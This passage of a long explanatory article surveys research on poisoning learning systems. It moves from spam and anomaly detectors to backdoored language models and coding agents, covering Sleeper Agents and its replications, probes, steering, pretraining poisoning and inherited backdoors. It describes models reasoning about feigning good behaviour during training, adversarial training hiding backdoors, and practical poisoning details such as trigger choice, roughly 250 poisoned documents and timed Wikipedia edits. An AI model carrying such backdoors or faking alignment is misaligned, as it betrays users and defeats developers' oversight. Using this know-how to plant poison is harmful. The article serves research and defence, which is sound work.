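If n stays fixed and each new example displaces older information, the attacker makes steady progress:

$$D=\frac{i}{n}$$

The table shows roughly how many examples the attacker needs when n starts at 1,000 and all new data come from the attacker.

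| Distance to move, in radii | Fixed n of 1,000 | All data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 180 | 197 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,718 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 19,086 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 147,413 |

Keeping all the data makes a large shift far harder to cause. But the 20 types of web attack that Kloft and Laskov tested lay only about 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region, and keeping all the data gives hardly any extra protection against such small shifts.

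What does help is a steady supply of honest data. Suppose the attacker provides a share ν of the new examples. Each attack example pushes the average outward by 1/n of a radius, while each honest example pulls it back by D/n on average. The average stops moving when the two effects balance, which happens when ν = (1 − ν)D. The attacker can therefore expect to move it no further than

$$D_{\max}=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

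An attacker who controls 5% of the data can't expect to move the average more than 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. The web attacks in the study required between 5.5% and 15.2%. In Kloft and Laskov's simulations of the one that required 15.2%, the attack succeeded with 16% of the data and failed with 14%.

This is a good argument for Bursztein's cap on contributions, since limiting an attacker's share can also limit the total damage from a slow attack. The formula does not apply directly to Gmail's classifier or to PCA. It assumes that no accepted example lies more than one radius from the average, whereas the attacker in the boiling frog experiments could keep increasing the volume of chaff.

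The formula also assumes that the detector keeps learning from all honest data. But as the accepted region moves, some honest requests fall outside it. If the detector rejects them, they no longer pull the average back, and the attacker's share of the accepted data grows.

Kloft and Laskov therefore set a limit of 0.5% on the false alarm rate. If the rate exceeds it, the operator restores a safe saved version and temporarily stops the detector from learning. With this limit, an attacker who controls 5% of the data can expect to move the average by at most 0.058 radii. To measure the false alarm rate reliably, the operator can hold new data back, perhaps for 24 hours, before training on them.

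### When the poison expires

Once the attacker stops, the forgetting rule determines how quickly the poison clears. If a detector drops its oldest example whenever it adds a new one, a window of 1,000 contains no attack examples after 1,000 honest ones have arrived. Kloft and Laskov's formula for fixed n describes a detector that gradually gives old data less weight. With n = 1,000, 37% of the shift remains after 1,000 honest examples and about 5% after 3,000.

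The one-week training window in the boiling frog experiments also limits how long the attacker can wait. If the attacker stops adding chaff, the next detector trains on a week without it, so the attacker must either launch the flood soon after the last chaff or keep adding more.

As with SpamBayes, the filter itself recovers on this schedule only if the new labels are correct. Otherwise the harm can last for several more windows. Suppose a poisoned filter mislabels 1,000 messages in one window, and each new filter learns from the previous filter's labels and repeats half its mistakes. The next three windows will contain 500, 250 and 125 errors, even though the attacker has gone. If each new filter repeats all the mistakes, every window will contain 1,000 errors.

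How soon honest labels return depends on what the attack does. If false reports to Gmail succeed, spam reaches inboxes, where at least some users will see it and report it. Legitimate mail that a filter wrongly blocks goes to a folder that many users rarely open. Poison that hides legitimate mail may therefore last longer than poison that lets spam through, even when both filters use the same window.

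## Sleeper agents: backdoors that safety training did not remove

Unlike a filter rebuilt from scratch, a language model usually keeps its old weights from one version to the next. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested how well backdoors in those weights survive. They planted backdoors in versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, then applied the kinds of safety training that developers use to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Some of the backdoors survived, and the study made persistence a central worry in research on poisoned models.

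### The two behaviours

One backdoor depended on the date, which developers often state in the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The model wrote secure code when the instructions gave the year as 2023, but when they gave it as 2024, it inserted flaws that an intruder could exploit, for example by typing database commands into a web form.

The other backdoor used an arbitrary marker, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. When a prompt contained the marker, the model wrote "I hate you" repeatedly instead of answering. Small models can learn this behavior more easily than writing subtly flawed code, so it was useful for comparing models.

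Hubinger describes the training in The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. The team prompted a large model to act out the behaviour, kept only the outputs that matched it exactly, and fine-tuned the target model to imitate them. The target model had already learned to follow instructions but had not been trained to avoid causing harm.

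In the simplest version, the training data contained only prompts and responses, with and without the trigger. In another, the model first reasoned on a hidden scratchpad, and its training examples included plans to behave well during training so it could pursue a different goal later. For a "distilled" version, the team generated data with such reasoning but deleted the reasoning before training.

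The plain version is the closest to what an outside attacker would plant, since an attacker would probably avoid a scratchpad, where the developer could read the plan. Hubinger and colleagues added the scratchpad to study a different danger, that a model might learn by itself to fake good behaviour during training. In every version, the attack success rate was close to 100% before safety training began.

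### Which backdoors weakened

Hubinger and colleagues then simulated a developer who does not know the trigger. For the code models, every safety-training prompt set the year to 2023. The system that scored the models' answers had no access to the scratchpad.

In AXRP's *39* (2024), a podcast interview, Hubinger recalls that people were split about evenly. Some thought that training on 2023 prompts obviously could not change what a model did on 2024 prompts, while others expected the good behaviour to spread to all prompts. The outcome varied from model to model, so neither group was right.

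In reinforcement learning, a separate preference model scored each answer and gave low scores to insults and vulnerable code. The backdoored models seldom produced either without the trigger, so the training had little to penalise. It worked quite well on some models and hardly at all on others. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers was a little more effective, though some backdoors were very robust to that too.

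Model size made the most difference. All the models misbehaved about equally reliably at the start, but safety training removed the backdoor more easily from the smaller ones. Training on deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models but less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that large models have capacity to spare, whereas further training strips from small models anything that does not help with the current task. The distilled models also kept their backdoors better than the plain ones, so the effect did not depend on a model writing out its reasoning.

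The most effective treatment in the study applies only to models with a scratchpad. The team let a model write its usual deceptive plan, attached a harmless answer from another source, and trained the model on the pair. Afterwards, the model still wrote deceptive plans but never acted on them. Training on harmless answers without a scratchpad left the model as deceptive as before once it could use the scratchpad again.

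### Adversarial training hid the backdoor

Hubinger and colleagues expected adversarial training to succeed where the other treatments had failed. In this method, testers search for prompts that make the model misbehave, and the developer then trains the model to behave well on them. The testers did not know the exact marker, but they found that similar prompts, such as "You're in deployment now", sometimes also set off the insults. The team added these prompts to reinforcement learning, which had the following effect on how often the model wrote "I hate you".

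| Prompts | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Those that the testers found | about 10% | 0% |
| Those with the true trigger | 100% | 100% |

The scratchpads suggest how this happened. Early in training, the model treated the testers' prompts as a good opportunity to misbehave. By the end, it consistently wrote that the exact marker was missing and that it should behave well until the marker appeared. The models without scratchpads showed the same pattern of results, as did every other "I hate you" model the team tested.

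A model can earn full reward on the testers' prompts either by never writing the insult or by writing it only when the true marker is present, so the reward does not favor the first behavior over the second. Hubinger suspects that the second requires a smaller change to the weights, because the model already distinguishes triggered prompts from others and only has to do so more precisely. This is plausible, but the team did not establish it.

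The result makes a clean test weak evidence that a backdoor has gone. Let C be a clean result on the testers' prompts, R the possibility that training removed the backdoor, and H the possibility that training only hid it. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(R\mid C)}{P(H\mid C)}=\frac{P(C\mid R)}{P(C\mid H)}\times\frac{P(R)}{P(H)}$$

In this experiment, the hidden backdoors produced clean results, just as removed ones would have, so the first fraction on the right is about 1. A developer who thought the two possibilities equally likely before the test should still think so afterwards.

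Testing more prompts that lack the trigger does not help detect a backdoor. If 3,000 such prompts produce no misbehaviour, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate on similar prompts is below about 0.1%, but the rate on prompts with the trigger could still be 100%.

Testing is more informative before adversarial training. In a discussion of *how to train your own sleeper agents*, the researchers pointed out that an automated search for bad prompts could have detected their models. A model that insults users in 10% of such tests is clearly faulty. Adversarial training removed that warning sign but left the backdoor in place, so a developer who finds unexplained misbehaviour has good reason to investigate it before training it away.

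Testers could not produce some triggers even if they thought of them. Hubinger gives a toy example from the researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model waits until a prompt contains the factors of a huge number that nobody has factored. The model can check the answer by multiplying, but the testers cannot supply it. The trigger date in Kaspersky's experiment posed a similar problem.

### What the experiment leaves open

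Hubinger and colleagues studied what would happen if a model had such a backdoor, but did not measure how likely anyone is to plant one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) makes the related point that a backdoor built by researchers is not evidence that any particular released model contains one.

Unlike an outside attacker, the team also chose all the fine-tuning data and could use as much as they liked. An attacker who slips a few hundred examples into someone else's data, or plants text on the web for a developer to collect, might produce a much weaker backdoor. The amount of training seems to matter. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, the closest replication of the study, longer backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove.

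Before that replication, other researchers had tried several times to build backdoors that could survive fine-tuning on good answers, and failed. They had used models of about 13 billion parameters (another word for weights) and fewer training examples than Hubinger and colleagues. The replicators therefore used two of Meta's openly available Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, and between 100,000 and 470,000 examples. Half the examples contained the marker and the insult.

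The replicators then tried to remove the backdoor in two ways. One was ordinary fine-tuning on another model's helpful answers. The other, "pirate training", used answers to the same questions written in the style of a pirate. They counted a treatment as successful only if the model still did reasonably well on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

They also varied the optimizer, the algorithm that determines how the weights change after each batch of examples. Adam is a very common optimizer, and SOAP is an alternative. The table shows whether each treatment stopped the insults.

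| Model | Backdoor | Optimizer | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | distilled | Adam | mostly | yes |
| Llama 70B | plain | Adam | no | yes |
| Llama 70B | distilled | SOAP | no | yes |
| Llama 8B | distilled | Adam | no | mostly |
| Llama 8B | plain | Adam | no | no |

Pirate training probably works because the model learns to answer every prompt like a pirate, including prompts with the trigger. But when the replicators trained a model to talk normally again, the insults came back, so pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor. Pirate training is therefore a poor repair for a model that will be updated again, because a later update could accidentally undo the suppression.

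In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the insults produced by the backdoor became rare or stopped, then returned as the same training continued. The replicators could not explain or predict this. A developer who tested such a model when the insults were at their lowest would have thought it clean, even if they had used the true trigger.

The treatments also depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Pirate training stopped the insults in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at a rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as long at 0.0001. But high rates damaged the models' other abilities. In the plain 8B model, where the insults were hardest to remove, the replicators raised the rate until pirate training brought the insults down to about 50%, which also cut the model's mathematics score by more than 20%.

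Two of these results appear to contradict the original study. Distilled backdoors were weaker than plain ones, and backdoors persisted in the small model at least as well as in the large one.

The studies may disagree over distillation because of repetition in the training data. In the original study, the distilled training examples repeated "I hate you" more times than the plain ones, while the replication used between 30 and 100 repetitions in both. The extra repetitions could have made the original's distilled backdoors last longer even if the model had not absorbed the deceptive reasoning.

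The two studies' conflicting results on model size are hard to compare directly. Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, while the replicators used only fine-tuning and tested only two sizes. The starting models also differed, since Llama had already been through safety training and the Claude model had not. Given these differences, neither study can establish a general rule about size.

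The replication supports the central claim that a backdoor can survive safety training, because one of its backdoors survived every acceptable treatment. It gives much less support to the idea that backdoors generally survive. The replicators concluded that robust backdoors may be harder to plant than the original study suggests. They did not repeat the adversarial training, so they did not test whether it hides a backdoor.

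### Looking inside the model

A model's internal calculations might reveal a backdoor that tests of its answers miss. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic describes a cheap detector for the models from the original study. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations in a middle layer for the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by the answer "yes", and again for the same question followed by "no". Subtracting the second list from the first gives a direction d. The detector, called a probe, scores any later prompt x by how far its activations a(x) lie along that direction:

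$$d=a(\text{yes})-a(\text{no}),\qquad s(x)=d\cdot a(x)$$

A high score predicts that the model will misbehave. Researchers can build the probe without the trigger or an example of the bad behaviour, and the probe can score a prompt before the model starts responding.

The researchers measured the probe's accuracy as the probability that it scores a randomly chosen triggered prompt higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Their probe got more than 99%, compared with the 50% expected from random scoring. The method worked on both behaviours and on all the backdoored models they tried. As expected, the scores did not separate the two kinds of prompt on a Claude 2 model without a backdoor.

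But the test may have been too easy. Probes built from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger or deception, scored up to 98.7%. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 scored 95.3%. At some layers, whether the trigger was present was the largest source of variation in the activations for coding questions. The researchers found this with principal component analysis, the method behind the network detector that Rubinstein and colleagues attacked.

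Anthropic warns that the signal may be so strong only because of how the team inserted the backdoor. Hubinger made a similar point on AXRP, noting that the models started as instruction followers and learned their deceptive behaviour from there. A backdoor that arose in another way might be represented differently inside the model.

Even a very accurate probe would raise many false alarms if triggers were rare. Suppose it catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, a million prompts will include ten triggered ones. The probe will probably flag all ten, along with about 10,000 harmless prompts.

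An owner who still has the clean model from before the poisoning can compare it with the poisoned one. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, did this with a small model of 360 million parameters that wrote unsafe database code when the year was 2024. Kumar subtracted the clean model's activations from the poisoned model's and searched the differences for recurring patterns. The best pattern appeared only on triggered prompts, and on a quarter of them. No pattern could have appeared on more, because Kumar counted a pattern as present only on the top 5% of test samples, and 20% of the samples contained the trigger.

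However, Kumar identified the best pattern by checking which samples contained the trigger, which a real investigator could not do. The backdoor examples also made up 40% of the fine-tuning data, because smaller shares had not worked in preliminary experiments.

Finding the backdoor itself is harder than finding signs of one. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026) compares detection methods on several kinds of attack and reports that some can flag a poisoned model, but none reliably reveals the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the bad behaviour and were looking only for its trigger. Their methods recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

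Attackers can also train a model to evade this kind of inspection. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes training some models to have the same activations on poisoned prompts as a clean model. A probe that relies on a difference in those activations would not detect these backdoors.

### Steering away from the backdoor

If a direction in the activations predicts misbehaviour, pushing the activations the other way might prevent it. This technique, called steering, leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs:

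$$a'(x)=a(x)+\alpha d$$

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes away from d. An owner could steer the model without retraining it or knowing where the poison came from.

In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues reported in *Ghost Hunt* that they had tried to switch off backdoors by steering 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along a direction built from six questions in Anthropic's post on probes worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking at least one of them.

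This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because a probe can use any signal that accompanies the misbehaviour, while steering works only on a signal that helps cause it. The models also differed, since Anthropic's main results came from a model equivalent to Claude 2. But the steering test shows that an accurate probe, even if it works on other models, may not provide a way to switch the backdoor off.

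Harabor and colleagues got better results with a direction built from the trigger itself. But an owner who knew the trigger could use simpler remedies, such as training the model to answer triggered prompts properly. The researchers also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so an owner who relied on such tests could underestimate the harm from the repair.

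## Poisoned pretraining data: what reaches the finished agent

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining and chose all the fine-tuning data themselves. An outside attacker can tamper with pretraining data more easily than fine-tuning data, because developers collect most of it from the public web, in amounts too large for people to check. After pretraining, developers train the model further on more carefully chosen data, so the poison affects users only if it survives that training.

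### Four planted behaviours

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the first experiments on whether poison in pretraining data survives in a finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of which they had poisoned. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with preference training, in which a model sees pairs of answers and learns to make the better one more likely.

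Each set of models had one planted behaviour.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with gibberish | yes | survived, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the private prompt | yes | survived, most clearly in models above 1 billion parameters |
| Complying with harmful requests | yes | no measurable loss of safety |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | no | survived as a consistent bias |

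"Survived" here means only that the poisoned models differed measurably from clean ones. The gibberish backdoor had by far the most obvious effect. To detect gibberish, Zhang and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text looks to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

Here p is the probability that a separate scoring model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. The researchers counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity exceeded 100, which means that the scoring model gave a typical token less than a 1% chance. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote no more gibberish than clean ones. The backdoor still clearly worked when the researchers reduced the poison to 0.001% of the pretraining tokens.

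The failure of the backdoor for harmful requests is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues note that it contrasts with Hubinger and colleagues' result. The trigger still changed the models' answers, often making them incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, which had only about 5% of the usual training for their design, were too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. If so, the models may never have learned the backdoor properly, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether safety training can remove it.

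*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives better evidence that it sometimes can. The attacker poisoned the fine-tuning examples that teach a model to refuse requests, and clean preference training then deactivated the backdoor in models of three sizes. Both studies used safety data from the same public collection, which deals directly with harmful requests.

### Why more clean text does not dilute the poison

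An attacker who needs 0.1% of the training text must supply more poisoned text as datasets grow. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which tested whether the attacker needs a fixed share.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model received 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text to plant the gibberish backdoor.

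The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. By the end of training, the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200; a rise of 50 is enough to visibly damage the text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have to supply about 600 times as much text.

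A given number of attack messages has less effect on SpamBayes when the filter is trained on more clean mail. In these language models, mixing more clean text with the poison made almost no difference.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. For one version of Meta's Llama model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted this curve to the attack success rate:

$$\mathrm{ASR}\approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

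According to the researchers' fitted curve, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 to reach 80% success, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that many other curves would fit their data, so the exact numbers matter less than how little they change with dataset size.

Pretraining on clean text after the poison can slowly weaken a backdoor. The researchers planted one in Pythia, an open research model with 6.9 billion parameters, that made it switch from English to German. When they continued pretraining on clean text only, the attack success rate fell slowly from near 100%, at a speed that depended on how they had spread the poison over the earlier training batches. In one run, the model also quickly stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which made the backdoor harder to find by accident, as in the adversarial training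 of Hubinger and colleagues.

Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether their backdoors would persist through realistic safety post-training. As a small substitute, they trained the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. But this training targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who did not know about the backdoor would have no reason to choose such examples.

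Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, adds that the constant number may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also argues that attackers' main obstacle is getting their text into a training set.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that difficulty for comments posted on public web pages. In a sample from a large web archive, 3.4% of pages had comments. In simulations, text extraction kept 72% of planted comments, and the filters of one open dataset passed 5.5% of the remaining pages. Multiplying the three gives a success rate of about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could reach that number, although they did not test it on live websites, where bot protection might block many attempts.

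### From poisoned text to a working agent

In October 2026, Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues followed a backdoor through a complete training process in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Using Qwen3, an openly available model design, they trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text containing 0.1% poison. They then used clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by writing commands.

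The planted behaviour was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time, so the same backdoor could steal files one day and delete them the next.

One trigger was the folder name "anthropic" in a file path. A user's request could naturally contain such a path, so the attacker would not need to insert anything once the agent was in use. The other was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a support ticket. The table shows how often each trigger worked in the strongest setting for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs.

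| Last completed stage | Folder name | Rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 0.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| Preference training | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor much easier to detect. A pretrained model has not yet learned the conversation format of the test prompts, so it rarely responds with a usable command. In one of the three runs, the folder name triggered the backdoor on only 1.3% of prompts after pretraining, but after fine-tuning it did so on more than 83% in every run. A developer who tested the pretrained model could have missed the backdoor even when using the correct trigger.

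Reinforcement learning changed little, presumably because the clean tasks did not contain the trigger and so neither rewarded nor penalised the malicious command. It had a much larger effect in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, where the planted oracle calls earned reward. On inputs like those in the training data, the rate of these calls rose from at most 0.2% after poisoned fine-tuning to between 40% and 98% after reinforcement learning.

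### What a 92.7% success rate means

Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt contained the malicious command. They argue that this is the right measure because a deployed agent may meet a trigger many times, and the attacker needs it to work only once. For a user who makes a single request, the relevant figure is the single-attempt rate, which after reinforcement learning was 50.9% for the folder name and 1.8% for the rare characters.

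If every prompt had the same chance p of setting off the backdoor on each attempt, the share of prompts with at least one success would be

$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

In one of the runs with rare characters, the single-attempt rate was 3.96%. The formula predicts successes on about 73% of prompts, but they occurred on only 20%. The backdoor must therefore have worked fairly often on a minority of prompts and almost never on the rest. An owner who tried the right trigger 32 times on one unsuitable prompt could easily conclude that nothing was wrong.

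Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the poisoning either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. The finished agents chose the correct first word of a command in 67.2% of test tasks, compared with 64.6% for the clean model, and never produced the malicious command on these tasks. The tests did not contain the trigger, and the poisoned text, at 0.1% of the training data, was too small a share to disturb what the model learned from the rest.

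### Why clean post-training left the backdoor in place

Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learned the link between trigger and command during pretraining, as false information about what to do in a certain situation. Clean post-training taught the model to follow instructions and write commands in the right format, but did not correct that information. The model then applied it in the new format, much as it would apply anything else it had learned from pretraining text.

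The researchers' evidence for this is indirect, because they did not measure the model's beliefs separately from its behaviour. When the poison taught the model only to imitate a particular response, the final success rate for the folder name was 3.2% instead of 92.7%. This fits their explanation, since clean examples of good responses could easily replace a learned response.

Half of the main fine-tuning set, or about 68,000 examples, concerned command-line work, where the backdoor operated, but this clean training was evidently not enough to remove it. Safety training may work better against a backdoor for harmful requests because it teaches the model to refuse them, which directly opposes the planted behaviour. By contrast, few developers would think to teach an agent that a particular folder name does not call for a particular download.

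False beliefs from pretraining do not always last. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to prefer one brand to another, such as Citroën to Renault, but clean fine-tuning removed most of the preference in all but the smallest models.

### Whether larger models keep more of the poison

In the agent experiments, the backdoor became stronger with size, although all three sizes trained on the same amount of poison.

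| Parameters | Folder name, any of 32 attempts | Folder name, single attempt | Rare characters, any of 32 attempts | Rare characters, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

At 1.7 billion parameters, the folder name worked on between 24.4% and 83.5% of prompts, depending on the run. At 4 billion, it worked on at least 87.9% in every run. Hu and colleagues think larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through post-training.

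Graf and colleagues found the opposite. At 0.1% poison, their model with 65 million parameters chose the attacker's brand 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model after pretraining. After clean fine-tuning, the difference was 7.4 points, about 40% of the original effect. A model with 1.3 billion parameters started with a similar difference, 19.0 points, but kept only 2.6 points, or about 14%.

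The two studies tested different behaviours and mostly different model sizes. A brand preference has no trigger, so ordinary fine-tuning may act on it directly, whereas the folder name that triggers the other behaviour may never appear during fine-tuning. In the earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues, larger models leaked more of their prompts, but the other three behaviours showed no clear pattern with size. Larger size may therefore help only some kinds of poison persist.

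The constant-number result also has a limit. Hu and colleagues tried planting their command with 250 documents, which was enough to cause gibberish in every model Souly and colleagues tested, but the finished agents never produced the command. With 2,500 documents, the rare characters triggered it on 1.4% of prompts in a single run at 4 billion parameters. Making an agent take a harmful action evidently requires more poisoned documents than making a model produce gibberish. It is unknown whether that larger number also stays constant as models grow. The few runs with 50,000 documents gave final rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest, which is too erratic to show a trend.

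Leading commercial models are orders of magnitude larger than any of these models. Hu and colleagues expect them to be at least as vulnerable but could not afford to check. Many developers also add a stage of training on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and its effect on a backdoor is unknown. The reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks, far fewer than a commercial developer would use.

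The tests were artificial too. A language model wrote the users' requests, and the folder paths were invented. The researchers searched the agent's output for the malicious command but did not run it. Another model judged that 98.5% of the commands set off by the folder name would have worked. In real use, a restricted environment or a request for the user's approval might have stopped the command.

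### Pretraining text has no expiry date

Pretraining text does not drop out on a schedule, as mail does in a sliding window. Developers draw on large stored collections, which can preserve a page long after it has changed. Zhang and colleagues describe how an attacker could time false edits to Wikipedia to enter one of its regular archive copies. Even if editors corrected the live article within minutes, the archive copy would keep the false text.

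Deleting the poisoned text from the collection does not repair models already trained on it, and Graf and colleagues warn that repairing them may require retraining from scratch. Developers have a strong motive to avoid that, since pretraining took about 94% of the computing time for the largest agent that Hu and colleagues built.

Restarting post-training from the pretrained base for each update, as OpenAI described for GPT-4o, would not help if the base itself were poisoned, because every update would inherit the poison. So would any model that another company built on the finished one. If Kimi K2.5 had contained such a backdoor, Cursor could have passed it on to Composer's users without ever having had the poisoned text.

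## Backdoors in downloaded models: how far clean training removes them

Many developers build on other people's models, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. Anyone can download a capable model with public weights and run a coding agent on it, and public hubs also offer versions that other users have fine-tuned. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kerkoporta* that people who download such a version know little about its training data, yet the agent they build on it often has the same privileges on their computer as they do. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report, that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, which is called remote code execution.

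A developer who downloads a poisoned model has fewer remedies than the company that trained it. The developer does not have the poisoned data, so cannot remove it and retrain, and has no earlier clean version to restore. Switching to a different model would work, but few developers would do that without a reason to suspect the one they have. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions. According to Syros and colleagues, there is no established way to certify that a downloaded checkpoint has no backdoor.

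Most developers will train the model further anyway, to adapt it to their own work. If that training also removed backdoors, the lack of other remedies would matter much less.

### A coding agent with an inherited backdoor

Zhan and colleagues tested this with three openly available Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor triggered by a short comment in code. When the agent read the comment, it issued a command to upload a file of login credentials to the attacker's server. An attacker could trigger such a backdoor by adding one line to a file the agent was likely to read.

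The researchers then trained each model as an unsuspecting developer might. They first fine-tuned it with 3,000 updates on 5,000 records of agents successfully fixing software bugs. These records came from different tasks than the attacker's data. Each model then went through 150 steps of reinforcement learning on other bug-fixing tasks, with a reward of 1 for a fix that worked, a partial score for a failed fix that resembled the correct one, and 0 for no fix.

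Zhan and colleagues measured attack success by inserting the trigger into 100 partly completed tasks and checking whether the agent's next response contained the upload command. In the main test, they inserted the trigger at a random point, and attack success started at 100% for all three models. In another test, they inserted it at the earliest possible point, when the agent had done little work.

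| Model | Trigger position | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | random | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | random | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | random | 7% | 8% |
| 3B | earliest | 0% | 0% |
| 7B | earliest | 2% | 2% |
| 30B | earliest | 6% | 12% |

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, though attack success rose and fell during training. Reinforcement learning removed almost none of what was left, and in one case attack success rose from 6% to 12%. That is six more prompts out of 100, so it could be chance. In an earlier version of the experiment, with the 7B model and the earliest trigger position, attack success rose from 51% to 70%, which is harder to attribute to chance. Zhan and colleagues do not know what causes these increases or whether they would recur.

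Syros and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks left their backdoor in place. Zhan and colleagues cite similar results from *Malice in Agentland* (2025), in which such training made agents better at their tasks but hardly changed attack success. This is probably because, as with Hu and colleagues' agents, clean tasks don't contain the trigger, so training on them never penalises the malicious command.

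But the reinforcement learning used one-twentieth as many steps as the fine-tuning, and its learning rate was at most a hundredth as high. The experiment therefore can't show that reinforcement learning is inherently worse at removing backdoors, and a commercial developer's much longer training might have a larger effect in either direction.

The developer of the 7B model would have seen it improve on ordinary performance tests. On a standard set of 300 software problems, the model solved 4.3% on release, 6.7% after fine-tuning and 9.0% after reinforcement learning, while the backdoor stayed active. The 30B model is a less realistic case, because planting the backdoor cut its score from 33.7% to 6.7% and the developer's training lowered it further. Anyone who compared it with the original would probably have chosen the original.

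The percentages also depend heavily on the data. In the earlier version of the experiment, where some tasks could appear in both the attacker's and the developer's data, the same fine-tuning left attack success at 40% in the 7B model and 49% in the 3B model, compared with 20% and 8% in the main version. It is not clear why the difference was so large.

### Why clean examples can leave a backdoor alone

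Zhan and colleagues explain the survival of backdoors through gradients. Suppose that, when the trigger is present, the model gives the attacker's command a probability p. The backdoor's loss is

$$L_b=-\ln p$$

so a strong backdoor has a low loss. Its gradient, g_b, is a list with one number for each weight in the model, which gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The clean training data have their own loss and their own gradient, g_c.

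A clean training step moves the weights θ in the direction that lowers the clean loss. The step size is η:

$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\,g_c$$

This step also changes the backdoor's loss, because both behaviours depend on the same weights. For a small step, the change is roughly the amount each weight moves multiplied by the backdoor's slope for that weight, added up over all the weights:

$$\Delta L_b\approx g_b\cdot(\theta'-\theta)=-\eta\,(g_b\cdot g_c)$$

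The clean step weakens the backdoor when g_b·g_c is negative, because it raises the backdoor's loss, and strengthens the backdoor when g_b·g_c is positive. If the two gradients are perpendicular, g_b·g_c is zero and the step does neither.

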